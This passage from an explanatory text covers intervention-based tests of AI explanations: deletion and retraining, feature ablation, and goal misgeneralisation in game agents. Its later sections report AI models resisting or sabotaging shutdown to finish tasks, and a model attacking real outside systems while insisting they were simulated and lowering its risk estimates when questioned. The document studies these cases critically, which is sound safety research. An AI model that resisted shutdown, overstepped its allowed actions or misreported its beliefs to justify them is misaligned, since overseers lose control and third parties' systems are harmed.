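Their solution is to add a copy of every training text, with the same label but most of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets. Because the training data then includes texts with missing words, a tester can score individual decisions without training a new model. The method suits developers who plan for it before training, since applying it to an existing model would change the model under study.

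### The shape of the hole

Retraining also creates a new confounder. Suppose a network is trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good heatmap highlights the object, so the tester blanks out the left side of some pictures and the right side of others. The retrained network can use the position of the blank patch to classify the picture. Accuracy then stays high, so the good heatmap gets a bad score.

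Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, measured this leak on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a network on the masks alone, which are black-and-white images of which pixels the tester would delete. Its accuracy reached almost 80% for one heatmap method, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs. They separated the leak from the rest with an identity from information theory:

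*I*(*x*′; *C*) = *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) + *I*(*C*; *M*) − *I*(*C*; *M* | *x*′)

Here *C* is the class, *M* is the mask and *x*′ is the altered image. *I* stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The left side is how much a retrained network could learn about the class from the altered image. The term *I*(*C*; *x*′ | *M*) is the part that comes from the surviving pixels, which the tester wants to measure, and *I*(*C*; *M*) is the part that leaks from the shape of the deleted region. The last term offsets this leak, but it is zero when the mask is plainly visible in the altered image, as when every deleted pixel has the same colour.

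Rong and colleagues address this problem by disguising the deletions. They replace each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four neighbours that share a side each have a weight of 1/6, and the four at the corners each have a weight of 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the method solves for all of their values together. They call the test ROAD, for "remove and debias".

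To see whether this helped, they ranked eight heatmap methods twice, once by deleting the most important pixels first and once by deleting the least important first. With a constant fill colour and retraining, the two rankings had a correlation of −0.01, compared with 0.61 with the new filling. The new filling also raised the correlation between rankings with and without retraining, from 0.15 to 0.84 for one order of deletion and from 0.09 to 0.94 for the other. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts the computing time for one method from 3,903 seconds to 33. Because the score then measures the original network, a duplicate that the network never used can't keep its accuracy high the way it does under ROAR.

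The shape of the deleted region still affects accuracy after retraining. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two kinds of random deletion on photographs of 200 bird species. Removing half of the pixels at scattered random positions and retraining gave 70.99% accuracy, while removing one random rectangle of the same area gave 28.15%. Neighbouring pixels resemble one another, so the pixels left after scattered deletion still show almost everything in the image, whereas a rectangle can remove the whole bird. Scattered deletion is therefore a poor matched control for a heatmap that highlights compact regions. This probably explains some of the success of SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which tend to remove whole objects.

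Song and colleagues then blurred existing heatmaps. Blurring a finished map can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78 of 81. They also proved that a map containing no information about the model can score better than one that does. In their construction, the label always equals feature 1, and the model-side variable is equally likely to point to feature 1 or feature 2. A map that tracks this variable sometimes deletes feature 2, so the label can still be read from feature 1, while a map that always flags feature 1 removes that information every time. They recommend reporting how blurry each map is alongside its score.

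### Random controls for language models

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, made the random control part of the score. Their method keeps the 20% of words that an explanation ranks highest, removes or replaces the others, and calculates how much of the model's original score survives:

retention = (*s*(flagged words) − *s*(empty)) / (*s*(full text) − *s*(empty))

In one example, a model scores the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" 0.78 for positive sentiment. It scores the flagged words, "gorgeous" and "seductive", 0.72 on their own and an empty text 0.50. Retention is therefore (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or 0.79. The tester repeats the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of words. If the flagged words have higher retention than 46 of these sets, the win rate is 92%. An explanation no better than chance would win about half the time. Damage from cutting up the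 text also affects the random sets, so it largely cancels out.

Basu and Chakraborty ran the test both by deleting the other words and by replacing them with stretches of text from elsewhere in the dataset, after filtering out words that would give away the label. They tested seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on four English tasks, and on sentiment in six other languages. The explanations came from gradients or from attention, the weights a model places on each word as it processes the others.

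Switching from deletion to filling could reverse the result. For Llama 3.2, on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, the attention explanations had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with filling. On long film reviews, the same model's attention explanations did better with filling (91.8%) than with deletion (71.3%). Other results were stable, such as Qwen 2.5's score of about 77% with both methods on the sentence task. Agreement between the two methods is better evidence than either number alone, because deletion and filling distort the text in different ways.

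With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of English task, model and explanation method had win rates below 50%. Basu and Chakraborty call these "anti-faithful", but only two were below 40%, so "no better than random" describes most of them more fairly. In three models, they also found almost no correlation between the win rate and plausibility, meaning how well the flagged words matched the words that people had marked as important. Because the method keeps the flagged words and discards the rest, a high win rate shows that those words came closer to being sufficient than random words did, but not that the model needed them.

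### Training a model away from a feature

Developers can also retrain a model to see how it performs on new data where a feature no longer predicts the answer. They leave the feature in the training data but discourage or prevent the model from using it.

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this with a penalty on gradients. They added a grey patch to a corner of each MNIST digit. In the training images the shade of the patch gave away the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network reached 99.6% in training but only 55% on the test, against 96% for the same design on normal MNIST. Its gradient maps highlighted the patch. Ross and colleagues then trained a network with an extra term in its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small:

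*λ* Σ (*A*ₙₔ · ∂/∂*x*ₙₔ Σₖ log *p*ₙₖ)²

*A*ₙₔ is 1 if a person has marked pixel *d* of image *n* as irrelevant and 0 otherwise, *p*ₙₖ is the probability the network gives to digit *k*, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore raises the loss whenever a small change to a marked pixel would alter the network's output. With the patches marked, test accuracy returned to 96%.

With the shades randomised and no retraining, the original network's answers changed and it scored 55%, which confirms that it relied on the patch, as the heatmap indicated. The recovery to 96% came from another network, and shows that the handwriting was enough once the patch was discouraged.

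A second experiment used small coloured images in two classes. In one class, the four corners were the same colour and the three pixels at the top middle were all different colours. Images in the other class had neither property, so a network could classify correctly using either rule alone. Networks consistently learned the corner rule, but when Ross and colleagues penalised the network for using the corners, it switched to the top-middle rule. As with the duplicate column in the hospital example, removing the corners and retraining would have made them look unimportant, even though every network trained without the penalty had used them.

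Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, edited the original model directly. Their classifier, built on a 70-million-parameter language model, learned to tell professors from nurses by reading short biographies. All the professors in its training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly. Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Use sparse autoencoders to find the internal features that contribute most to the classifier's accuracy. There were 67.
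2. Inspect the texts that activate each feature, and judge whether the feature is relevant to the task. Marks and colleagues judged 55 irrelevant, including features that promote words associated with women.
3. Ablate the irrelevant features by setting them to zero.
4. If necessary, train the edited classifier further on the same biased data.

The test used new biographies, with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The original classifier was right about profession 61.9% of the time, while its answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time. Deleting the flagged features raised its accuracy on profession to 88.5% and lowered the match with gender to 54.0%, close to the 50% expected by chance. In the group where it did worst, accuracy rose from 24.4% to 76.0%. Further training raised accuracy to 93.1% overall and 89.0% in the worst group, almost the same as a classifier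 trained on balanced data.

The improvement before any further training is evidence about the original classifier's reasons. Only the 55 features had changed, so they must have carried much of its dependence on gender. The classifier had also already learned something about profession, since that remained after the features were deleted. The result applies to the 55 features as a group, and any single one could have been irrelevant. The gains from further training show what the edited classifier could still learn.

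Developers can also intervene while a model is still learning a behaviour. Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes chosen directions from a model's activations during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a narrower task. In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) took a related approach but used a penalty instead of removing directions. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns a narrow bad habit, such as giving wrong financial advice, also starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects.

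The researchers compared a model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice and looked for features that could both induce the harmful behaviour in the original model and reduce it in the misaligned one. They chose 20, then repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty on any movement of those features in the harmful direction. Across six kinds of bad advice, harmful answers on unrelated prompts fell by an average of 93%, while the models remained almost as good at giving the bad advice they were trained to give. Penalising random features instead, as a matched control, did not reproduce the effect. This supports the claim that the 20 features were a main route to misalignment in ordinary fine-tuning.

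When Ustaomeroglu and Qu continued training for longer, the harmful answers gradually came back despite the penalty. They searched again and found other features in the same layer that could produce the behaviour, and penalising both sets kept it lower. The model had come to use substitute features, much as the retrained hospital model came to use a substitute in the records. If a behaviour returns after long training with a feature blocked, that feature may still have produced it in the original model.

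## Changing the world of a game-playing agent

Deleting pixels from a photograph affects a single answer, whereas a game-playing agent makes thousands of decisions in a row, each of which affects what it sees next. People therefore usually explain its play in terms of strategies and goals. Developers typically train such agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent plays repeatedly and training adjusts its network to make actions that lead to reward more likely. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for turning what it observes into actions. Because the game is a program, a tester can move an enemy or a coin and let the agent play on.

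### Claims based on heatmaps

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain game-playing agents. They collected 46 claims from 11 papers in a pool of 90. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence. In one of those three, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent left the pellet and carried on as before.

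Other claims were too vague to fail. One paper explained why an agent shot at a diver by suggesting that it had noticed the diver but misunderstood it as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues doubted that any experiment could refute a claim about "misunderstanding". That is a little harsh, since a tester could redraw the diver to look less like an enemy, but the claim itself made no such prediction. They proposed writing every claim in a standard form:

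{concepts *X*} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation *R*}, resulting in {behaviour *B*}

Their first example comes from Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. According to a popular account, agents learn to open a tunnel through the bricks and aim the ball at it. In the standard form, this explanation is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, and it therefore moves the paddle to send the ball there. This requires two inferences, one from the heatmap to what the agent has learned and one from what it has learned to what it does, and either could be wrong.

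### Editing the game's state

The Breakout program stores the game as a list of facts called the game state, such as where the ball is and which bricks remain. A drawing routine turns the game state into pixels, and the agent's network turns the pixels into an action. Most saliency methods blur or cover some of the pixels, which can give the network images that the drawing routine would never produce and that are unlike those it was trained on. A blurred patch also doesn't correspond to anything in the explanation, which is about tunnels. Atrey and colleagues therefore used Toybox, a reimplementation of Atari games, to edit the game state and let the drawing routine produce the image as usual.

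They distinguished three classes of edit:

| Class | Pixels change | Game state changes | Relevant concepts change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Yes | No | No | Adding noise too faint for a person to notice |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | Yes | No | Reflecting the board across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | Teleporting the agent to a new position |

The class of an edit depends on the claim being tested. Moving the ball preserves the relevant concepts if the claim is about the pattern of bricks, but not if it is about the distance between ball and paddle. A fat-hand edit is meant to change one thing but also changes others that matter, so it fails Woodward's requirement to leave the other causes alone. A semantics-preserving edit can refute a claim if the agent's response changes when it should stay the same. Many tests need an edit that changes only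 the relevant concept, which neither class describes.

### A tunnel, a score and five enemies

Atrey and colleagues ran three case studies with three kinds of saliency map: one based on gradients, one that blurs small regions and one that masks whole objects.

To test the claim that the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, researchers slid the brick pattern sideways. If the tunnel caused the high saliency, the saliency should have moved with it. Instead, saliency on the tunnel was weaker after a shift to the left and stronger after a shift to the right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so the researchers also moved the bricks, ball and paddle to the left together. The original saliency pattern still did not reappear. The high saliency depended heavily on the tunnel's location, so it was poor evidence that the agent recognised tunnels in general.

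This experiment tested the heatmap, not where the agent sent the ball. An agent could aim well at tunnels on both sides even if the maps differed, because a network need not process both sides of the screen in the same way. Testing the behaviour would require continuing the game from each edited frame and counting how often the ball entered the tunnel.

The second study did measure behaviour. Amidar resembles Pac-Man, and the maps often gave the displayed score as much saliency as the player's own character. Since the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to keep its place in a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues manipulated the displayed number in four ways:

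- They reset it to 0 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They replaced it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 time steps.
- They fixed it at one value between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and subtracted between 1 and 20 at every time step.

All four manipulations changed how much reward the agent earned over the first 1,000 time steps, typically because it died early, but saliency on the score followed almost the same course as in normal play. For the object-masking maps, the correlations between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, so even the largest accounts for less than 8% of the variation. The main text describes all but one of these correlations as statistically insignificant, but the appendix reports all of them as significant except the 0.041 for the fixed score. Part of the association may be an artefact of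 how Atrey and colleagues handled early deaths. When an agent died early, they held its reward constant and set its saliency to zero, so a death affected both measures.

The heatmap highlighted the score, which should not matter, and changing the score did change the agent's play. But the heatmap couldn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would harm its play most. The memorised route is still only a hypothesis, because a score that counts down never occurs in normal play and may have disrupted the network. Scrambling an irrelevant part of the screen of the same size would have been a useful control. A more direct test would display the score from a later point in a familiar route and check whether the agent made the turns that belong there.

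Before their third study, Atrey and colleagues had noticed that enemies near the player seemed more salient, which suggested that the agent had learned to identify and avoid nearby enemies. They recorded 1,000 frames of play with five enemies, then moved salient enemies nearer to the player or farther away. In the object-masking maps, distance made almost no difference to saliency in either case.

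In the blur-based maps for the recorded frames, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies, only one still showed a statistically significant relationship, with a correlation of −0.126. Much of the original pattern therefore probably came from something else that tends to happen when enemies are near. They had fewer measurements for the other four enemies, so they could have missed a modest effect. The study tested only the heatmap. An agent might reliably dodge nearby enemies whatever the map looked like, and testing this would require putting an enemy in its path.

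Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot establish them.

### A sensible heatmap for the wrong strategy

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found that heatmaps for a trained agent highlighted the ball and both paddles, much as a person would expect. But the computer opponent constantly follows the ball, so its paddle's height is a good guide to the ball's height. When the researchers made the opponent invisible, the agent could no longer even catch the ball. It had relied on the opponent's position, even though the ball was visible.

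A missing paddle makes the screen look unfamiliar, which could itself make the agent play worse, so a second edit is useful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which the opponent stays visible but stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. The agent also plays worse in this version, where an unfamiliar screen is less likely to be the cause.

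This is one of more than 224 variations they made by overwriting the memory of 33 Atari games. Most are meant to make the game easier, since a harder game could lower an agent's performance through difficulty alone. In a study of 15 games, ordinary players improved on 13 of the edited versions and did worse on two. IMPALA, the deep-learning agent that coped best, lost more than half of its performance on 10 of the 15.

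These drops show that the agents depended on something the edits changed, but not what the agents were trying to do. A change that makes a game easier for people may still be unlike anything the agent saw in training. In one version of Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road where all the cars are stationary. An agent that no longer crosses may have lost its skill at crossing, its aim of getting across, or both.

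### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found a change to a game that leaves the agent's skill largely intact. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, so an agent that sought the coin would have behaved the same as one that just went right.

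After training an agent on 100,000 generated levels, the researchers moved the coin to random places the agent could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent in new conditions keeps its capabilities but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

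An agent running right will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so without a baseline its success rate could be mistaken for evidence that it seeks the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the training in *CoinRun* and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that only moved or jumped to the right got it in 55.50%. The small difference may well come from the trained agent's greater skill at avoiding hazards.

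In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) ran a neater control by making the coin invisible. Their agent earned almost the same reward as before, so seeing the coin had barely contributed to its success.

Varying the coin's position during training largely prevents goal misgeneralisation. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced it, and a higher proportion reduced it further. In Shah and colleagues' version, training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to seek them anywhere. As with retraining after deletion, these results come from newly trained agents, not the original one.

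The agent might still have been heading for the wall at the end rather than just going right. To test this, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, which favours the "goes right" explanation.

The critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides training, gave its highest estimates beside the wall. Across 950 images, its estimates were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The critic and the part that chose the actions had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Gradient heatmaps for the critic highlighted the wall and occasionally the coin, so the heatmaps alone did not show whether the coin affected its estimates.

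### Telling a goal from a lack of competence

If an agent dies on its way to the coin, we learn little about its goal. Shah and colleagues illustrate the difference between losing competence and pursuing an unintended goal. They used an agent trained to visit coloured spheres in the correct order, alongside an expert that showed it the way. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which shows a loss of competence. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the partner and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties. This is evidence that following its partner had become its goal.

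Their definition of goal misgeneralisation therefore requires that the agent could still achieve the intended goal in the new setting. They count an agent as capable of a task if it would perform the task well after a little extra training or a change of prompt. They acknowledge that this standard is provisional, but it stops testers from treating every failure as evidence of a goal.

Langosco and colleagues offer a more formal criterion, which compares two probabilities for the path *τ* that an agent takes:

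*p*_agent(*τ*) = Σ_R *p*(*τ* | *R*) *η*(*R*)

*p*_device(*τ*) = Σ_d *p*(*τ* | *d*) *η*(*d*)

The first probability is the chance that the agent takes the path if it is pursuing some goal *R*, averaged over possible goals. The second is the chance that it takes the path if it is following some fixed rule *d* for reacting to what is in front of it, averaged over possible rules. The weights *η* are the prior probabilities of the goals and rules. If the first probability is higher and the reward is low, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal.

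They tried this on scripted paths in a 20×20 grid, using negative log probabilities, where a lower number means a more probable path. Paths that led directly to the goal's old location scored 14.1 as goal-directed and 30 as rule-following, so the criterion classed them as goal-directed. Paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route scored 72 and 69, so it classed them as rule-following. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and its result depends on which goals the tester thought to include.

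There is also more than one explanation for why the agent moves competently past the coin. Moving the coin changes both where the coin is and what stands beside the end wall. The agent might be indifferent to coins, or it might fail to recognise a coin that isn't next to a wall. In Davidson's terms, it could lack the desire for the coin or the belief that the object is a coin, and it would run to the right in either case.

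### Levels that separate candidate goals

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that if two goals have the same best policies in every training setting, a capable agent may have learned either one. A tester therefore needs settings where the best policies differ.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define such settings precisely. Let *V*ᴿ(*π*; *θ*) be the score that policy *π* can expect on level *θ* under the intended goal *R*, and let *P* be a proxy, a different goal that usually rewards the same behaviour. A level fails to distinguish the two goals if

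argmax_π *V*ᴾ(*π*; *θ*) ⊆ argmax_π *V*ᴿ(*π*; *θ*)

A proxy is indistinguishable from the intended goal in an environment where every policy that is best for the proxy is also best for the intended goal. For example, if the cheese in a maze is in the top-left corner, we can't tell whether an agent's goal is "reach the cheese" or "reach the corner". Moving the cheese usually lets us tell the two apart.

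The definition helps explain why a few distinguishing levels may not be enough in training. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and 1% of levels distinguish the goals. An agent that always pursues the proxy loses at most 1 point on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is within 0.01 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best score could therefore produce an agent that pursues the proxy. In two of Abdel Sadek and colleagues' three games, ordinary training produced proxy-seeking agents until about 10% of the levels distinguished the goals, while in the third, 1% was enough to prevent this.

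They also tested methods that choose training levels by regret, which is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese has moved, so these methods can find distinguishing levels without anyone naming the proxy. In the corner game, all of the methods produced agents that sought the cheese when only 1% of the available levels distinguished the goals. But the methods need a good estimate of the best achievable score. In a game about collecting keys to open chests, one method did worse than ordinary training because it based this estimate on the agent's own past results.

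To examine individual agents, Abdel Sadek and colleagues created 122 test levels by moving only the cheese in a maze, keeping the walls and starting point fixed. Some agents reached the cheese in some positions but not in others, so a tester who tried only one new position could have reached either verdict about the same agent.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested many more candidate goals. They trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes, with either one goal throughout or one goal followed by another. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 runs for each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. They separately recorded runs in which the agent reached neither object, so that getting lost did not count as a preference.

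To check whether the choices were consistent, they gave each object a score *s* for each agent and modelled the chance of choosing *A* over *B* as

*P*(*A* over *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*s*_A − *s*_B))

A difference of 1 between the scores corresponds to choosing *A* about 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences among combinations they had never seen in training.

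Shape generally influenced these preferences more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in a single comparison, in which an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. One pair of objects is a poor basis for a general claim about which features matter. Brown and Young used only one network design and trained each agent once, so their ranking of shape over colour may not hold for other network designs or training runs.

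Agents trained on one goal and then another also kept some attraction to features of the first goal, even when the second did not share them. A tester who considered only the second goal would have left some of the agents' actual preferences off the list of candidates.

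## Changing the situation of a language-model agent

A language-model agent learns about its surroundings almost entirely through text. It reads an instruction, writes out its reasoning, issues a command, reads the result and starts again, sometimes for more than a thousand steps. Testers can therefore change the agent's situation by editing the text, much as they would move a coin to test a game-playing agent. They can change what the user asked for, or what the agent has learned about the people its actions might affect.

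### Resampling a transcript

The transcript of a run records every instruction, thought, command and result. Resampling means running the model again from a chosen point in the transcript. A test usually has four steps:

1. Cut the transcript just before the decision of interest.
2. Let the model continue from the cut many times, and count how often it takes the action.
3. Change one piece of evidence or one instruction before the cut, and count again.
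4. Make a matched control edit, and count again.

The effect of the edit is

P(action | do(edit)) − P(action | do(control edit))

Suppose an agent deletes a customer's file in 60 of 100 continuations of the original transcript. It deletes the file in 58 of 100 when the tester changes the customer's name, and in 12 of 100 when the tester adds a note that no backup exists. The note lowers the deletion rate by 46 percentage points compared with the name change, which supports the explanation that the agent deleted the file because it assumed there was a backup. Small samples give imprecise estimates; an action that occurs in 3 of 25 continuations could have a true rate anywhere from about 4% to 30%.

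If a continuation lasts several steps, the agent's new commands need results, which testers usually get from another language model. These invented results may look wrong to the agent. The continuation also keeps everything the agent did before the cut. The tester edits the evidence for a belief rather than the belief itself, so the tester has to check that the belief changed. If it didn't, an unchanged action is no evidence about whether the belief mattered.

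### Why some models resist shutdown

Palisade Research, an AI safety group, reported in 2025 that some models sabotage a shutdown to finish a task. The models were working through maths problems when they received a message that asking for the next problem would shut down their machine. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, and sometimes did so even when the user had told it to allow the shutdown. Self-preservation would explain this, but so would unclear instructions, because the models had orders both to solve the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop them.

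In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, a Google DeepMind team tried to separate the two explanations by putting Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment and varying the instructions. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Situation | Immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| Shutdown notice arrives partway through the problems | 7% |
| User has said in advance to comply with any shutdown | 84% |
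| User has said that shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and a newer model will replace this one, which will be wiped | 100% |
| Shutdown request arrives only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

Google DeepMind counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately requested the next problem, which triggered the shutdown. A model that first saved its work or submitted its answers early counted as non-compliant, so the 93% of runs that were non-compliant did not necessarily involve sabotage. Palisade, by contrast, counted only successful sabotage. When the user had given the advance warning, the model's actions in the non-compliant runs ranged from looking through the files to trying to disable the shutdown script. In all of these runs, the model wrote that it needed to finish its task or avoid losing its progress.

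The instruction that produced 100% compliance made two changes at once, giving shutdown priority and telling the model to keep requesting problems. In some earlier runs the model had issued no command at all, apparently because it treated this as the way to accept a shutdown. Part of the rise from 84% may therefore come from clearer directions about how to comply. Because the team had rewritten the instruction in response to Gemini's failures, they also tested whether it worked on o3 and o4-mini. In more than 500 runs, neither model tried to avoid shutdown.

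Palisade had meanwhile tested its own clearer instructions, which reduced resistance without eliminating it. Google DeepMind saw fewer failures, and its stricter definition of compliance can't explain this difference because it should have produced more. When Google DeepMind ran Palisade's instructions in its own environment, they worked less well than Google DeepMind's instructions, so the exact wording appears to matter a great deal.

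Palisade's later study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), supports this. It covered more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. Several of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown mechanism. Resistance depended on how strong and clear the instruction not to interfere was. Models were also less likely to obey it in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than in the user's message. Some models interfered up to 97% of the time despite an explicit instruction not to, so the perfect compliance in the Gemini experiments does not hold for every model and wording.

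### What obeying a clear order leaves open

In the comments on Google DeepMind's post, one reader objected that current models give a lot of weight to following explicit instructions. A model might reason that staying switched on would help it reach its goal, and still obey a clear order because it gives the order more weight. Its obedience would then not show that the self-preserving reason was absent, since the order could have outweighed it. The reader was concerned about instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would all pursue certain things, such as not being shut down, because they are useful for almost any goal.

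One investigator replied by distinguishing two kinds of self-preservation. In the narrow kind, a model resists shutdown because it would stop the model from finishing the task it has just received. In the general kind, training has given the model a tendency to preserve itself whatever the task. The investigator thought instruction-following and the narrow kind were enough to explain the results. The general kind might also be present, but this experiment was no longer evidence for it. The reader answered that the narrow kind was already the worrying one, because a model that thinks harder will notice that the same reasoning applies to many more tasks.

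Both sides accept that the unfinished task was a reason for the resistance. The test in which the shutdown came after the task supports them, because the model complied fully. A model that valued survival for its own sake would still have had a reason to resist, so full compliance counts against a strong survival drive. But it is consistent with the narrow kind of self-preservation, which predicts that a model will resist shutdown only so that it can submit its answers.

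The threat of replacement was a weaker test than it looks because the team added it to instructions that already produced 100% compliance. It could only have revealed a drive strong enough to overcome an explicit order of priority. Adding it to the version with 84% compliance could have revealed a weaker drive. When Palisade warned models that they would never run again, resistance rose substantially in every model tested, although its researchers thought the models probably recognised the situation as fictional. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for self-preservation may exist and considers this environment too noisy to measure it.

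### An agent that called its targets simulated

A more serious case arose in 2026, when models attacked real computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve hidden data from a practice network. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, and then gained access to a real company's database. In its reasoning, it repeatedly described the internet as a simulation.

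In its initial July report, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and concluded that the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic withdrew that conclusion in its September study, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based on what the model said it believed. If the models attacked because of this belief, evidence against it should have made them less likely to attack.

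The researchers resampled the transcript at two points, while the model was exploring its surroundings and just before it committed to its plan. At each point, they added technical details that made the environment look either more real or more simulated. At the second point, evidence of a real system raised the share of continuations in which the model said the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of out-of-bounds actions stayed near 45%. If both rates come from the same continuations, then in at least about 33% of them (88 + 45 − 100) the model said the target might be real and still took an out-of-bounds action.

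It is less clear how much the model's belief changed. Anthropic also asked the model, at the end of resampled continuations from both points, whether its actions might affect real people or systems. The model acknowledged that they might 10% of the time without added evidence and 17% of the time with evidence of a real system, a difference within the margin of error. If the model came to believe in real harm in only another 7% of continuations, that belief could have lowered the action rate by at most 7 points, even if it always prevented the attack. By this measure, the edit was too weak to test the belief. But in another of Anthropic's tests, the model acknowledged possible real effects almost 90% of the time when asked a similar question shortly after it committed to its plan. Its answers depend so much on the wording and timing of the question that we can't tell from either test what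 it believed.

The model's behaviour did change when the researchers made a blunter edit, adding a line stating that the system was live on the public internet and not a replica. The model then never continued along its original route, although in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to carry out the plan. Its beliefs about whether the target was real therefore had some influence on what it did.

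Both results would fit a simple rule in which the model goes ahead unless it is, say, at least 95% sure that the target is real. Evidence that raises its estimate from 10% to 60% would change what it writes but not what it does, while a flat statement that raises the estimate past 95% would stop it. The model's real reason would then be "I can't be certain this is real". That is a much weaker claim than "this is simulated", which is what the model wrote, and a much worse justification for an attack.

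### Signs that the belief followed the plan

Several of Anthropic's other results suggest that the model's plan shaped its stated belief. When the researchers showed fresh copies of the model the results of the original commands, one at a time, the copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, so the model could recognise such evidence. In the original run, it clearly treated incoming evidence this way only three times, or about 1% of the time.

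The timing also fits poorly with the idea that the model adopted the plan because it was confident it was in a simulation. It was most willing to acknowledge real-world effects shortly after it committed to the plan. By about the 250th of nearly 1,900 actions, the rate of acknowledgment had fallen to around 15%. It later dropped almost to zero, then jumped to about 40% after a compaction, in which software replaces the older part of a long transcript with a summary. Only the model's record of its own work had changed at that moment.

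When the model admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission and asserted that everything was simulated in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When asked why it would proceed at those odds, it lowered the estimate to 1–2% or less without any new evidence. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge harm (27% versus 13%) when the question came as a private note that operators would not read.

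The researchers also looked for unspoken doubts in the model's activations. They used the template lens, which scores how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words such as "probably" and "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6% of positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2% in a matched control. They also used a natural language autoencoder, which turns activations into a written description that may be wrong. Among 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the autoencoder's descriptions indicated a real environment in 44 (19%).

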